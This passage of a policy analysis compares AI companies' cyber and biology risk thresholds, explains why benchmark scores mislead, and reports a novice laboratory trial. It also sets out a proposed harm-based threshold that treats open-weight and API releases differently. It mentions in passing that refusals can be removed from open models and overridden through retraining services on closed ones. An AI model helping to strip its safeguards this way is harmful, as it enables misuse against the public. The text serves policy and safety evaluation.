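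Western companies also disagree about thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's High level in cyber depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect. In April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and reported that the model had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

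Western thresholds are also hard for outsiders to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the company itself wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. By contrast, anyone with the published scores can calculate whether a model crosses a yellow line.

A yellow line can still serve as an early warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety, because estimates of risk are uncertain. If a model crosses the line well before it can help a novice, the line provides such a margin.

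### Why scores mislead

An evaluator who gives a model few attempts or weak tools will understate its skill. Differences in attempts and tools may largely explain the gap between CAISI's and Meta's CyBench results for gpt-oss. Token limits also matter. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit on AISI's simulated attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

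Refusals can also lower a score, as they did at first in OpenAI's biology comparison, although users can remove them from a model with open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that retraining the model, as an attacker would, gives a better estimate of the upper limit. Of the assessors in the table, only university researchers have retrained Qwen models, and only for security tasks.

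Other problems push scores up. Public questions and tasks, such as those in WMDP and CyBench, may have been in a model's training data, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish. Some tests have also become too easy. Anterola and colleagues exclude CyBench from their proposed indicators because leading models now solve about 93% of it. A low CyBench score still shows that a model is weak at cyber tasks, provided the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, but a score above the laboratory's threshold no longer singles out an unusually dangerous model.

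Scores also go out of date. Reflection published its results for Qwen 3.8 Max about three months after Alibaba published the weights.

In cyber, most of these problems make Qwen look weaker than it is. Short runs, simple tools and old models all understate the capabilities of models an attacker could download today, and only leaked tasks clearly overstate them. In biology, it matters more that the tests leave out hands-on skill. A knowledge test can greatly overstate how much a model would help a beginner, and a large laboratory trial has tested this directly.

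### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

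The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the judges did not know which group had produced the results.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

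The language models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

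The researchers blocked all models except those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the trial included no Qwen model. But two of the available models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were also in Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 study. Both beat the human experts on BioLP-Bench, where every Qwen model scored far lower. If models that good at written troubleshooting did not measurably raise the share of beginners who finished, the Qwen models of mid-2025 probably wouldn't have either. The trial ran without safety classifiers, and people also use downloaded models without them.

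The researchers suggest several reasons why high benchmark scores didn't lead to completed tasks. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching.

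The result is weak evidence that language models don't help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Because it tested beginners, it can't show what a model adds for a trained biologist. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

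Qwen 3.8 Max's high biology scores in Reflection's tests don't show that it has reached CB-1 or High, because models that beat experts on similar tests produced no clear gain in the laboratory. But the trial gives little reassurance about Qwen 3.8 Max, which Alibaba released as open weights a year after the trial ended. A stronger model could help more, and nobody has repeated the trial with Qwen.

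### A common threshold that counts how a model is released

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way to measure each threshold. Companies could still set stricter ones. Anterola and colleagues compared only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but an outside tester could apply the cyber threshold to any model.

For cyber, they estimate the extra harm that a model causes in a year. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

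extra harm = exposure × extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more, or 5,000, with a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They put the chance of success at 60%, the model's completion rate on AISI's simulated attack, and the harm per success at $4 million. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

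The exposure factor is 1 for a model offered through a public programming interface (API) and 2 for a model with open weights, which anyone can copy and modify.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
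| Internal use only | About 0 | Below $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk. They treat it as a rough guide, because the law refers to a single incident and the estimates cover a whole year. To bring the estimated damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's, while an open release starts at 200%.

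These numbers are too uncertain to settle a release decision. The researchers assumed the factor of 2 without a source or measurement, and the estimates leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. The estimate for a model that never completes the simulated attack is still about $50 billion through a public API, so it would be about $100 billion with open weights. By this method, the estimates for openly releasing models much weaker than Mythos Preview would also be far above the guide, so the dollar figure does little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

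The researchers therefore base their minimum threshold on AISI's 32-step attack rather than on the dollar figure. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a limit of 100 million tokens and with the agent software and number of runs fixed in advance. The rate counts as distinguishable from zero if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the method they chose for calculating the interval, a single completion is enough. One success in ten runs, for example, puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

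Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten runs, which crosses the proposed threshold if AISI and CAISI used the same limit. GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish it in any of its ten runs, although OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. An open model that only matched GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore stay below the threshold. No institute has published a result for Qwen 3.8 Max on this test.

Above this minimum, the proposal has a separate level for finding and exploiting real flaws, measured with CyberGym. The researchers describe CyberGym as far from saturated, with a best score of about 20%. That already looks out of date, since Tencent scored 84% with an open model.

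The proposal would mean running the simulated attack before publishing an open model's weights. A model that completed the attack would need enhanced safeguards, but most of the safeguards the researchers want auditors to check depend on keeping the weights private. The developer would therefore have to limit access to vetted users or reduce the model's attack skills before release. The researchers say the threshold should inform release decisions but not determine them, and that no body currently has the power to enforce it.

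They don't propose a working threshold for biology because no single available test covers the whole path to a weapon, has backing from several groups and still leaves room for models to improve. They say a threshold would need evidence that a model raises the chance of success by a factor fixed in advance, such as two, at the stages where physical work and practical skill hold people back. They treat expert-level scores on the Virology Capabilities Test as only a precondition, because leading models already have them. Qwen 3.8 Max's high scores on SecureBio's tests would not by themselves meet such a threshold.

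Existing trials can't settle whether any model has reached a factor of two. In Anthropic's small trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Hong and colleagues' range for laboratory work, 0.74 to 2.62, includes two.

### Should open weights face a stricter line?

Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models mainly because anyone can modify them and nobody supervises their use. The developer also can't limit release to certain kinds of users. Retraining can damage safety training even when the user means no harm. Since the developer can't add protection later, any margin of safety has to be in the threshold.

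The main argument against a stricter line is that it would give up some benefits of openness. Defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems, which helps them respond to attacks without depending on a few suppliers. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's internal workings. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people can adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

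Closed models are also less secure than the comparison suggests. People have misused them through ordinary apps, and the retraining services their developers sell can override the models' refusals. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open weights are only twice as risky as a public API, while vetting users cuts the API's risk by a factor of more than 200. If those estimates are roughly right, a strict threshold should apply to any public access to a dangerous model, and whether its weights are open matters less.

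Tse and colleagues say that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the added risk comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. This applies to Qwen 3.8 Max but hardly to the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. However, a hosting company can sell access to a large open model to people who can't run it, so its size is only partial protection.

How strict a threshold should be also depends on how well society can cope with misuse. Tse and colleagues count this as a fourth part of their threshold, alongside the model's capability, its users and the conditions of use. Better software security or routine screening of DNA orders could justify a higher threshold later. Open models can speed up improvements in software security, since defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws.

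The case for a stricter line is therefore stronger in biology than in cyber. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, so a delay before release is valuable. Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and finished its safety evaluations. A delay helps less in biology, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to prepare. But the evidence for placing a line is also weakest in biology.

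*Beyond the Binary* recommends that government institutes develop the thresholds and test methods for open releases, starting with what open models can do in specific threat scenarios. In cyber, AISI could test Qwen 3.8 Max on the same simulated attack it used for Kimi K3. Biology would need new trials like Hong and colleagues', with more participants and with current models, including open ones.
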